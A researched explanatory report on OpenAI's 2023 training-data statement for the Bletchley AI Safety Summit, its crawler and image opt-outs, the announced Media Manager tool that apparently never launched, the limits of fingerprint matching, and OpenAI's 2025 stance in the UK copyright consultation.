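# OpenAI's 2023 training-data statement for the Bletchley summit and the undelivered Media Manager

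## What did OpenAI say about its training data before the Bletchley summit?

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Models like these learn from training data, meaning the text, images, audio and video that a developer feeds into them. In October 2023, at the UK government's request, OpenAI published an account of its safety policies. A short section, "Data Input Controls and Audit", covered where the training data came from, what the company filtered out, and how creators and website owners could keep their own material out. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a more ambitious tool for creators that it aimed to have in place by 2025, but no launch is on record.

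### The government's request

OpenAI made its 2023 statement for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups met to discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that had done so by 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's web page of company answers also links to a seventh, from Inflection.

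On the same day, the UK Government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which suggests what a good policy might contain in each of nine areas, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated material. The ninth area is "data input controls and audits". Data input controls are measures that determine what enters the training data, such as filters and lists of excluded websites. A data audit is a systematic check of a dataset's contents, by the developer or by outsiders.

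Companies did not have to follow any of it, and the government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Six of the nine areas matched voluntary commitments that many leading companies had made in July 2023. Training data was one of two areas the government added to these because it expected that managing the risks would take more than the companies had promised.

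The government's reason for adding it was that data shapes what a model can do. A developer that knows what is in its dataset can better predict the model's abilities, even before there is a model to test, and can take out material likely to produce dangerous ones. The government grouped its suggestions into four practices:

1. Collect data responsibly. Before gathering anything, a company should work out which laws apply, including its legal basis for using the data and any copyright questions, and should consider gathering no more than it needs.
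2. Audit the data before training on it. Automated classifiers can do the bulk of the search, with people checking their work. Outside specialists can help too: a biosecurity expert may spot a passage of use to a weapons maker that a layperson would pass over. The company should write down what it finds.
3. Act on the results. The usual step is to remove the harmful material. A company might instead keep some of it, label it, and use it to teach a model to refuse related requests.
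4. Let outsiders examine the data. Because training data is commercially sensitive, the government suggested giving auditors privacy-preserving access, or a synthetic dataset with the sensitive parts taken out. It also wanted companies to share some information about their audits with users and regulators.

The government conceded that a model may work out for itself something its developers left out of the data, so removal is one layer of defence among several. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary from MIRI, a research institute concerned with existential risk from AI, rated data controls lower still, calling them "fine, though pretty minor". A thin answer on data would therefore show how much a company was willing to tell the public about its data, but would not by itself show that the company was careless about safety.

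### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI (2023) answered the data question in fewer than 250 words, about half of them on opt-outs, rules under which a developer may use content for training unless the owner objects. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reflects a later edit by OpenAI, because it uses the name "Preparedness Framework" for a policy that the company's October 2023 announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, still called the "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Small changes elsewhere in the text are therefore possible.

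OpenAI began by listing three sources of training data for its large language models, including those behind ChatGPT: information publicly available on the internet, information licensed from third parties, and information from users and the people OpenAI employs to train its models. It said the "vast majority" was publicly available. OpenAI gave no percentages, named no dataset or licensor, and did not say how much of what users typed was used in training. The list covers only language models. OpenAI mentioned DALL-E later, in connection with an opt-out, but did not say where its training images came from.

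OpenAI then wrote that it did "not seek" information behind paywalls or from the "deep web", a loose term for pages that search engines do not reach. (The current version of OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses "dark web" instead, which is much smaller.) The wording describes only OpenAI's intention. If a reader copies a subscription article onto a public forum, a crawler can collect it there without anyone at OpenAI having sought anything behind a paywall. The claim could therefore be true even if the dataset held a good deal of paywalled writing.

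OpenAI said it filtered out "certain data" that it did not want its models to learn from or reproduce, and listed hate speech, adult content, sites that primarily aggregate personal information, and spam. It introduced the list with "such as", so there may have been others. It did not describe how the filters worked, how much they removed or how often they missed. The personal information category covers only sites that mainly compile people's details, not an address or a phone number on an ordinary web page.

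### How the opt-outs worked

The rest of the section was about people who did not want their content in the training data. OpenAI offered two controls to website operators and one to image creators.

Both website controls relied on robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. A crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) is supposed to read this file first and look for rules under its own name. Compliance is voluntary, so the file works only against crawlers whose operators choose to respect it. OpenAI's crawler for material that it might use in training is GPTBot. The company published documentation for it in early August 2023, as Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023) reported. The documentation came with a list of the internet addresses GPTBot used, at that point a single block of sixteen, so that an owner could check a site's logs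 for visits. To turn the crawler away, an owner needed two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The top line applies the rule to GPTBot, and the slash below it stands for the whole site. An owner could block only part of a site by putting a directory name after the slash.

OpenAI called this "an easy means", and it is easy for the person who runs the website, but its effect is limited. The rule applies only to the site where the file sits, so developers can still collect copies of the same article or picture from other sites. Even a subdomain needs its own file, according to *Robots for AI crawlers*, specification.website's technical guide for site owners. The guide also warns against "treating disallow as deletion", because whatever a developer has already collected stays in its training sets. This mattered in 2023 because OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, in March,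 five months before it told anyone how to block GPTBot.

An illustrator who shows her work on a social network or a marketplace also cannot use the control, because she cannot edit that company's robots.txt file. The 2023 wording did not cover pages that somebody else's crawler had gathered, since OpenAI spoke only of keeping GPTBot from accessing a site. OpenAI may well have used such pages, because it wrote in *Approach to data and AI*, from May 2024, that its public data came mostly from "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls". It added that it excluded sources that had opted out, a broader assurance than the one it gave before Bletchley.

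The other name that owners could block was ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT uses it when it opens a web page on behalf of someone who has asked a question, and in 2023 the same name covered plugins, the add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services. A robots.txt rule against ChatGPT-User was a request not to make these live visits. It did nothing about GPTBot, so an owner who wanted to stop both had to write a rule for each. OpenAI nevertheless listed it among its measures for expressing "preferences regarding AI training", where it does not really belong. (OpenAI stopped saying that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.)

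When OpenAI announced DALL-E 3, the new version of its image generator, in September 2023, it also introduced a form for creators to opt their images out of training, as PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023) reported. For creators with their own websites, OpenAI recommended blocking GPTBot as the easiest route. Everyone else had to upload each image they wanted left out, with a description of it. The opt-out applied only to future models. The Decoder, in *DALL-E 3 now available for paid ChatGPT accounts, artists can opt out*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no way to remove images from DALL-E 3 itself, and thought this would probably be very difficult or impossible.

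The form had one advantage over robots.txt in principle. It applied to an image rather than a website, so OpenAI could have used the uploaded copy to look for the same image wherever a crawler had found it. The 2023 section contains nothing about whether OpenAI did this or what happened to an image after its owner submitted it.

Artists had to submit each picture they wanted kept out of training. Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on *The Hunger Games*, estimated that going through his work would take months, and said he would not do it. He told Bloomberg News, in a report The Star ran as *Dall-E 3 is so good it's stoking an artist revolt* (2023), that the process felt "like a charade". Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, called it "ridiculous" to make people hand over copies of their work so that OpenAI could avoid training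 on it. She thought the burden should lie with the company that benefits. OpenAI replied that it was early days and that it wanted to improve the experience. It would not say how many people had completed the process, so it is unclear whether the form kept out a meaningful number of images. By then, some artists were looking for other ways to protect their work. Users had downloaded Glaze, a program that subtly alters a picture so that an AI system misreads its style, 1.5 million times.

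The 2023 section gave writers, musicians and filmmakers without their own websites no control over the use of their work. In May 2024, OpenAI said Media Manager would cover text, audio and video as well as images.

### Set against the four practices

OpenAI came closest to what the government had asked for on responsible collection, where it described avoiding paywalled sites and honouring opt-outs. But the government had also asked about the legal basis for using the data and about collecting less of it, and OpenAI addressed neither. It focused mostly on the rights of creators and site owners, which the government had mentioned in half a sentence. OpenAI was facing questions about those rights in the autumn of 2023. Its answer gave readers useful information about copyright but very little about whether the training data could make a model dangerous.

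The word "audit" appears only in the section's title, and the text describes less than a full audit. Filtering could count as part of one, since a filter has to detect hate speech before removing it, and the government listed filters among the tools of an audit. But an audit also produces findings, and OpenAI reported none. It also described no human checking, no outside experts and no record of what its datasets contained. The government had suggested five kinds of material to look for, and OpenAI's filters touch on two of them.

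| What the government suggested looking for | What OpenAI said it removed |
|---|---|
| Information that could add dangerous capabilities, such as weapons manufacture or terrorism | Nothing named |
| Private or sensitive information | Sites that primarily aggregate personal information |
| Bias | Nothing named |
| Harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech and online abuse | Hate speech and adult content |
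| Misinformation | Nothing named |

The empty top row matters most, because dangerous capabilities were the government's main reason for raising the subject. The gap is also odd given what OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the statement. Before releasing GPT-4, the company had asked testers to find out whether the model could help someone acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own, but that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI traced the risk to the model's ability to produce information that is public but hard to find. OpenAI's training data consists mostly of public information, yet in the data section the company does not address the obvious question of whether the most dangerous material could be removed before training.

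OpenAI may have filtered such material without saying so, or it may have decided that filtering would not help much, which would have been reasonable given the government's own doubts. The remedies it did describe apply later in a model's development. For instance, after tests of GPT-4's hacking skills, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests.

OpenAI's statement only partly covers mitigation, since the company removed some data but tied none of the removals to an audit. The statement doesn't cover external scrutiny at all, because it describes no outside access to the training data. OpenAI had allowed outside inspection of other work. It let the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, test early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources, and it paid for third-party audits of its security.

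The data section also describes only existing practice. OpenAI applied filters, had documented its crawlers and provided a form. Elsewhere in the statement, the company said it was developing its Preparedness Framework and planned to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 for work on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to the "voluntary commitments" set out at Bletchley. Whatever that phrase covers, the data section promised no new tool and set no date or target, so OpenAI could not later have broken a pledge in it by failing to build something.

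### How outside reviewers scored the answers

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, soon compared the companies' answers with the government's paper. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published their findings as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The researchers split the government's paper into 42 practices and gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for failing. At least two people scored independently. OpenAI got 74% of the 84 possible points. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75% each, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

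The 74% is a total for all nine areas, not a score for data alone. The reviewers attributed OpenAI's lost points mainly to its not yet having published its policy on scaling up to more capable models, and partly to its security controls. Data has little effect on the total. If the government's four data practices make up four of the 42, they are worth 8 points, and a company could have scored nothing on data and still finished with 90%.

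Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* covers only how long the company keeps its users' data and when it may train on their conversations. The reviewers thought Anthropic had misunderstood the question, but it came first overall. The misreading is partly excusable because Anthropic gave its answers in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), three weeks before the government published the practices by which the reviewers judged the company.

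Google DeepMind (2023) gave the fullest account of an internal check. A team that wants to use a dataset must submit a request to a dedicated data team, which reviews the data's origin, content and licence with legal, ethics and security staff and can have the data modified before use. This is much closer to what the government meant by an audit than anything OpenAI described, though it too happens entirely inside the company. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that none of the six companies met the practice of letting outsiders assess the training data and sharing the results of audits.

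## What was Media Manager meant to do, and could it have worked?

OpenAI announced Media Manager on 7 May 2024, nine months after telling website owners how to block GPTBot. *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) called the company's existing controls "incomplete solutions" because many creators do not run the websites that carry their work, and other people quote, remix and repost it elsewhere.

Media Manager was meant to let creators and content owners tell OpenAI what they owned and whether they wanted it "included or excluded" from machine learning research and training. It would have to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, a problem OpenAI had not yet solved and said would take "cutting-edge machine learning research". OpenAI's stated goal was "to have the tool in place by 2025", and it hoped the tool would set a standard for the industry.

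Four weeks later OpenAI gave the US Copyright Office a fuller account. Two of its staff had met the Office's lawyers on 28 May, and Tom Rubin, the company's chief of intellectual property and content, summarised the meeting in a letter dated 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), Media Manager would identify works "based on how they appear or are otherwise perceived". It would not rely on metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file, because people can remove it. Owners would be able to set a preference for a particular work, in any medium, wherever it appeared online.

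Rubin wrote that OpenAI planned to launch the tool in early 2025 and offer it to copyright owners globally. Strictly, "by 2025" means before the year begins, so either the date had slipped a little or OpenAI had always meant it loosely. Both versions state an intention rather than a binding commitment.

Other ideas in the letter were more tentative. OpenAI was exploring whether it could exchange preferences with other AI companies, so that an owner's choice in one system would apply in another. It was also considering whether the tool could deal with digital impersonation. Its first priority was still to design the product in consultation with creators and regulators, which suggests that much of the design was undecided with less than a year to go.

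### Blocking a location and excluding a work

Suppose a photographer puts a picture on her own website. A newspaper publishes it under licence, and a stranger copies it from the newspaper and posts it on a forum without permission. The picture is now on three sites.

A robots.txt rule is a location-based opt-out. The photographer can keep GPTBot away from her own site, but the newspaper controls access to the second copy and the forum's operator controls access to the third. Rasin (2025) concludes that under such a scheme it is "essentially impossible" for owners to give or refuse consent effectively. The rule is also blunt, since some creators want to withhold only certain works, as VentureBeat pointed out in *OpenAI will release a Media Manager tool in 2025*.

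The site's operator often has not made a choice either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found few opt-outs. In the Czech and Slovak samples, most of the opt-outs came from a dominant web platform's default setting. A rule in robots.txt may therefore reflect a hosting company's settings, and its absence is weak evidence that a photographer is happy for developers to use her work.

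A photographer could instead put her opt-out instruction in the picture's metadata, so that it travels with the file. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, explains that this often fails because the social network X strips some metadata from images when users upload them, and plain text can't hold metadata. A screenshot of the picture is a new file without the instruction.

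Media Manager was supposed to recognise the picture itself. If that worked, one claim would cover the copies on her site, in the newspaper and on the forum, and she could leave her other pictures available for training.

### The steps such a tool needs

OpenAI published no design for Media Manager, so the following steps are inferred from what the company said the tool would do and from similar systems that others have built or proposed.

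1. Prove ownership. The photographer registers her picture and shows that she holds the rights.
2. Make a fingerprint. Software computes a short code from the picture's content, in such a way that similar pictures get similar codes.
3. Find matches. Software computes a code for every image in the training data and looks for codes close to hers.
4. Apply the preference. OpenAI removes the copies it finds, or uses them only as she allows.
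5. Retrain, or wait. Deleting a file does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the choice takes effect only when OpenAI trains another model.

Researchers at the University of Surrey and Adobe had already built a prototype along these lines. *DECORAIT* (Balan, Black and colleagues, 2023) described a registry in which creators store an image's fingerprint and state whether developers may train on the image. The European Commission later studied a registry for the whole EU. Under that plan, described in Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a developer would compute a fingerprint for each item it collected and check it against the owners' entries.

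Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reported in July 2026 that the study judged the registry technically feasible but proposed a pilot first. Media Manager could have been simpler, because OpenAI had to check only its own data. Even so, early 2025 was an ambitious target if experts still wanted a pilot two years after OpenAI's announcement.

### Finding the copies

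*MONET* (2026), a paper on a large open image dataset, explains how one simple fingerprint works. The software turns each image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and records whether each one's value is above or below the median, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. Two images whose codes differ in only a few places are probably copies.

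The software sometimes groups different images as near-identical because the code captures little more than an image's rough layout. It grouped a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug because each was a small object on a plain background.

Mistakes like this add up quickly over a large dataset. The expected number of wrong matches for one claimed work is the number of images times the false-match rate. Take, purely for illustration, a rate of one in a million and a training set of a billion images:

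1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

The photographer's one claim would match 1,000 unrelated pictures. If owners claimed a million works, there would be a billion wrong matches, or an average of one for every image in the dataset. If the errors fell at random, about 63% of the images would match at least one claim by mistake.

Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) makes the same complaint, that at web scale "even modest error rates" produce huge numbers of wrong and missed matches. Bitkom is a German digital industry association with a stake in the question, since its members include nearly all the big global technology companies, but a modest error rate does produce a huge number of errors at that scale.

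A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more real copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) measured this trade-off in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They altered images and then searched for the originals in a collection of 98,985 images, mostly product photographs. They allowed one false match per ten million comparisons, which would still mean 100 false matches for each claim in the example above. The best method matched 75.5% of the altered copies. ISCC, the open standard at the centre of the Commission's study, matched between 43% and 46%, depending on the length of the code.

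The result depends heavily on how the picture was changed. Every method worked almost perfectly on compressed and resized pictures, so if the newspaper had only shrunk the photograph, its copy would be easy to find. If a picture editor had cropped it to 70% of its width and height, the 64-bit ISCC code would have found the right original only 12% of the time, against 98% for a neural-network method. If the forum copy was a screenshot with other material around the picture, even the best method would have succeeded only 18% of the time. Wolters Kluwer's claim that fingerprints like ISCC can recognise a work despite cropping is therefore too optimistic.

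Computing the fingerprints is cheap. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the cost at $0.66 to $2.81 per million images for three of the methods they tested. At those prices, a billion images would cost less than $3,000, excluding the cost of decoding the files. The team did not time a search of that many images.

Wrong matches also do less damage here than in most uses of the technology. If a tool wrongly excludes a picture, OpenAI loses one image among a billion, and the picture's owner usually loses nothing. OpenAI could have tolerated many such errors while claims were few, but with millions of claims it would have needed a second check on each match. Balan and colleagues added a model to their prototype that compares the two images directly, because a single cut-off is hard to set at scale. Kazempourradi and colleagues instead checked whether details in the two images lined up, but this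 did not improve detection. Most of the remaining errors were near-copies whose details did line up, such as the same artwork on different phone cases.

Some of those near-copies would be correct matches for an opt-out, since a photographer presumably wants the tool to find a recoloured version of her own picture.

Adaptations and quotations are harder to recognise. Newton-Rex expects content recognition to miss cases such as a bootleg of a concert, the lyrics within a song and a screenshot of an article. The audio tests partly support him. When Kazempourradi and colleagues raised recordings by two semitones, the music fingerprint with the best overall score recognised only 6% of them. A new performance of the same song would presumably be even harder to recognise.

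The tool would also need a rule for how much to remove when one work quotes another. If a review quotes a paragraph of a novel, excluding the whole review overrides the critic's wishes, while excluding only the paragraph may go beyond the novelist's rights, since copyright law often permits quotation. OpenAI may have hoped that its own models would recognise works better than existing fingerprints do, but it published no results showing whether they could.

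### Whose picture is it?

A fingerprint can show that two pictures match, but not who owns them. The photographer, the newspaper and the person who reposted the picture could each try to register it. Bitkom says that anyone could register somebody else's work in the existing "do not train" registry run by the company Spawning. Digital signatures do not solve this problem, because they identify the person making the claim without proving that the claim is true. The registry backed by the Commission's study would not "adjudicate ownership", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

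OpenAI could have accepted requests to exclude a work without proof of ownership, since a false request does little harm. But owners were also supposed to be able to include works, and a false claim matters more there, because someone who posted another person's photo on a forum could grant permission that only the photographer has the right to give. One workable rule would be that any objection overrides any permission.

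That rule is hard to apply to licensed material. OpenAI had deals with publishers including Le Monde and the Financial Times, and said in the May announcement that it might use partners' content for training. If the photographer refuses to allow training on a picture but the newspaper permits it, whose decision counts may depend on a contract between them that OpenAI has never seen.

To use a tool like this, owners must also trust OpenAI with their work. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract*, a 2024 legal analysis, predicted that owners would hand over large amounts of metadata and content samples, giving OpenAI a valuable database. Artists had made a similar complaint about the DALL-E form. A partial remedy is to run the ISCC software in a web browser, which would let an owner compute a fingerprint without uploading the work. OpenAI did not say whether Media Manager would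 offer anything like that.

### Objections to the design

Some critics objected to any opt-out, however well the matching worked. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns on AI training. He thought the tool was unfair because it left the work of opting out to creators. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* relayed his comment: "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it."

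*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, by far the most common way to opt out. Many wanted to use it once the researchers had explained it, so low take-up does not mean that creators are content. Newton-Rex gives the example of AudioSparx, a music library that let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI. Only 10% of them opted out, although some of the others may have liked the deal.

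The best reply is that Media Manager would have reduced the work for people who did use it. The photographer would have registered her picture once instead of tracking down each copy. Picture agencies and music publishers could have registered whole catalogues for their members, and the Commission's study provides for such bulk entries. This reply is weaker if every AI company runs its own tool. Copyright Alliance's *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don’t Work* argues that an average owner cannot even know about all of them. Sharing preferences between companies would have helped, but OpenAI was only exploring that idea.

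Evan Everist, a partner at the law firm Dorsey, argued that copyright owners have no duty to object in advance, because the law already forbids copying without permission. He suspected that Media Manager was "more about PR".

How far he is right depends on the country. In the EU, a text and data mining exception lets developers analyse works without permission if they have lawful access, so owners who want to stop commercial training have to opt out. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported that Aviya Skowron of the research group EleutherAI thought OpenAI was simply preparing to comply with EU law. The United States has no such opt-out rule. OpenAI maintained that training was fair use and needed no permission, which would make Media Manager voluntary. If that argument fails, Everist is right, because a creator's silence would not make the copying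 lawful.

Andrian Cyhan, an intellectual property lawyer, doubted that the tool was practical, noting that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify content, according to PetaPixel. But those platforms have a harder job in one respect, since they must judge uploads quickly and a wrong decision can take down someone's video. OpenAI could check its data slowly before training and discard doubtful cases. It would still have the same trouble recognizing altered copies, and for material from the open web it would lack the account records that platforms hold about their uploaders.

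An opt-out also does not affect models that have already been trained. Goldman quoted a musician who compared OpenAI to a burglar who robs a house and then asks his victims which items he should leave alone. OpenAI would answer that it trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so an excluded picture need not be used again.

That does address future models, but Newton-Rex points to two gaps. Old models stay in use. GPT-4, for example, finished training in August 2022 and was still available in November 2024. Developers also train new models on text and images produced by older models, which may have been trained on the excluded works. OpenAI said in the May announcement that it increasingly used AI models to "clean, prepare and generate data".

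Newton-Rex concludes that opt-outs do not work. He is right that no tool could find every version of every work, but Media Manager should not be judged by that standard. The photographer's robots.txt rule protects one copy out of three. A work-level opt-out as accurate as the better methods would probably also have caught the newspaper's copy, and the forum's unless it was a screenshot or heavily altered. That would have been a substantial improvement, even if the tool failed on cover songs and paraphrases. But she would have had to take OpenAI's word that her picture was gone, because outsiders cannot search the company's training data.

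## What happened to Media Manager?

As of early December 2026, there is no record of OpenAI launching Media Manager, cancelling it, or explaining what became of it.

### The missed date

In August 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that Media Manager was "still in development", according to PetaPixel. That is the company's last known comment on it. In December OpenAI made a long series of product announcements that did not include Media Manager. On 1 January 2025 TechCrunch reported that the tool had not appeared.

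BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) relays TechCrunch's findings. A former employee said, "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it." Someone outside the company who coordinates work with OpenAI had discussed the tool with it but received no updates. A member of the legal team involved with the tool had become a part-time consultant. DesignRush's *OpenAI Promised Media Manager Tool Remains in Limbo Amid Copyright Concerns* names him as Fred von Lohmann and dates the change to October 2024.

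The claim that Media Manager was a low priority is plausible but weakly supported, since it rests on anonymous sources. As BGR pointed out, none of it came from OpenAI, and insiders may not have full information. An employee of a large company can easily miss a small project in another part of it. Von Lohmann's move to part-time work is easier to check, but it is weaker evidence because lawyers go part-time for many reasons.

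Some of the coverage also made claims that the evidence did not support. Business Today's *OpenAI delays launch of media manager tool to help creators opt-out* (2025) reported a delay in its headline, although OpenAI had not announced one. BGR wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the tool since May, but OpenAI had mentioned it in both the June letter to the Copyright Office and the August comment.

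Whether the tool was already late on 1 January 2025 depends on what "by 2025" means. DesignRush noted that the phrase could technically cover the whole year. The June letter's "early 2025" is the best guide to what OpenAI intended, and on that reading the first reports of a missed deadline came a few months too soon. After 31 December 2025, the tool was late on any reading.

BGR guessed that OpenAI might be waiting for the copyright lawsuits against it to end, when it would know what it could legally train on. The guess fits the timing, since the lawsuits are still going on, but nothing from OpenAI supports it. About a dozen of the cases, including those brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times, are now before one federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. He had not yet ruled on whether the training was fair use when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix,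 2026) described the litigation in November.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a robots.txt signal shared by several AI providers. In 2024, it had been exploring a similar exchange of preferences for Media Manager. The new signal applies to a website, though, and the announcement does not mention Media Manager.

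### The update on the Bletchley commitments

In February 2025, when Media Manager was due according to the June letter's timetable, OpenAI published an update on the voluntary commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The update covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, outside testing, security, the reports it publishes with new models, and the labelling of AI-generated images and video. It has no section on training data and does not mention Media Manager. The closest it comes is the phrase "data redaction", listed without explanation among safeguards for deployed models.

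OpenAI did not have to mention Media Manager in the update, since it had announced the tool six months after Bletchley and outside the summit process. Leaving out training data altogether is harder to explain, because the UK government had asked about it before Bletchley and OpenAI had answered. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since the update describes a clean energy hackathon and a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT. The update does not say whether the filters and opt-outs of 2023 had changed.

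### OpenAI's case against a legal opt-out

OpenAI said much more about opt-outs that month in its submission to a UK government consultation on whether Britain should have its own text and data mining exception. The government offered four options and initially preferred the fourth.

| Option | What it would do | Support among respondents | OpenAI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 10% | Against |
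| 1 | Require a licence in all cases | 81% | Against |
| 2 | Create a broad exception with no opt-out | "Very low" | For |
| 3 | Create an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules | 3% | Against |

OpenAI submitted its answers to the UK's copyright consultation on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. It published them and sent them to a parliamentary committee on 2 April (OpenAI, *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation*, 2025).

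Much of the argument in OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) concerns what would happen if an opt-out worked. OpenAI wrote that if owners could reserve their rights collectively and "easily", most copyrighted data might become unavailable, and only the wealthiest companies, with large stores of their own data, could train advanced models. OpenAI counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, although three pages earlier it had mentioned its project to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. It added that an opt-out would hold back uses that do not compete with creators, such as spam detection and medical research.

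OpenAI also argued that an opt-out would be hard to run. It wrote that the EU had no clear technical standard, that owners reserved their rights in different ways, and that developers struggled to tell which works were off limits. Companies adjust their models often, and OpenAI said each new training run would need a legal review to check for newly reserved works. It predicted "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

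The rest of the argument was that developers can choose where to train, so a stricter British law would send investment and researchers to other countries. OpenAI said it had been able to invest in the United States because American copyright law has exceptions "including fair use that protect AI development". This treats the fair use question as settled, but Judge Stein still had to decide it in OpenAI's own case 21 months later.

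OpenAI suggested three conditions for the exception. Developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, not distribute those copies or use them for anything else, and take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing material. The first condition would rule out pirated books, but none would let a photographer who had put a picture on a public website keep it out of training.

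Google, by contrast, backed an amended version of option 3 and said that rights holders "should have choice and control", according to *UK AI and copyright consultation* (2025), a comparison of the two companies' submissions by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Google also insisted that training on the open web must be free, so it was not offering to pay. But its answer shows that a company with interests similar to OpenAI's could accept a legal opt-out, at least one built on existing controls such as robots.txt.

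### Does this conflict with the 2024 announcement?

OpenAI told the UK government that robots.txt cannot distinguish between files on a website and that people can strip metadata from a work. In 2024 it had given much the same reasons for building Media Manager, but now it used them to argue against legislation.

In the submission, OpenAI says that no machine-readable standard for opting out works at scale, "especially at the level of individual works". Media Manager was supposed to work at that level and, on OpenAI's timetable, was due within weeks or months. Yet OpenAI did not mention it in any of its answers about opt-out technology. The omission suggests that the project had stalled, but only weakly, because a company arguing that opt-outs are impractical has little reason to advertise one it is building.

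Two of OpenAI's objections to option 3 also apply to Media Manager. The tool was meant to make it easy to exclude a work, and OpenAI now warned that easy exclusion would leave developers short of data. The tool would also have required OpenAI to check for new claims before each training run, the burden OpenAI now described as a cycle of verification and removal.

OpenAI's best defence is that a company can sensibly want to try something difficult voluntarily without wanting to be legally liable whenever it fails. With its own tool, OpenAI could decide how close a match had to be, which proof of ownership to accept and when to launch. If the tool missed a copy, the owner would have no new legal claim. Under option 3, OpenAI would have had to honour every valid reservation, and missing one could have made the copying unlawful. OpenAI asked the government to give developers a chance to correct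 honest mistakes before they faced any penalty.

That answers the objection about the burden of checking, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about lost data, because an excluded picture is missing from the dataset whether the law required OpenAI to remove it or OpenAI chose to. A voluntary tool could also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its rivals could keep using the works it had removed. OpenAI could not easily replace those works. In the same June 2024 letter that gave the launch date, it told the Copyright Office that partnerships could not supply enough data to train advanced models. Media Manager was therefore practical for OpenAI only if most owners left their work in. OpenAI may have expected that they would, given how few creators use the existing opt-outs.

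The two positions are therefore compatible, but only if creators have no right to rely on the tool. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opt-outs will stay hard to enforce as long as developers control how opt-outs work, and that they are effective only alongside transparency requirements. OpenAI wanted those requirements kept general too, and opposed having to list individual works or web addresses. Media Manager supports this argument, because OpenAI had only stated a plan, and a photographer who waited for the tool had nothing to enforce when the planned date passed.

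### What the UK government concluded

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, the UK government said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses, most of them from the creative industries. Many respondents used template answers, so the 3% support for option 3 is a poor measure of public opinion, but it does show that the compromise had little support on either side.

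Developers and creators disliked the opt-out for opposite reasons. Several developers predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be of little use, while creators predicted that opting out would be too difficult, so most works would stay available by default. The government could not tell who was right. It reasoned that if many owners opted out, developers would need licences for much of their data, roughly as they do now. If few did, the result would look like option 2. The opt-out could therefore end up close to either of the arrangements it was meant to improve on, depending on how easy it was to use.

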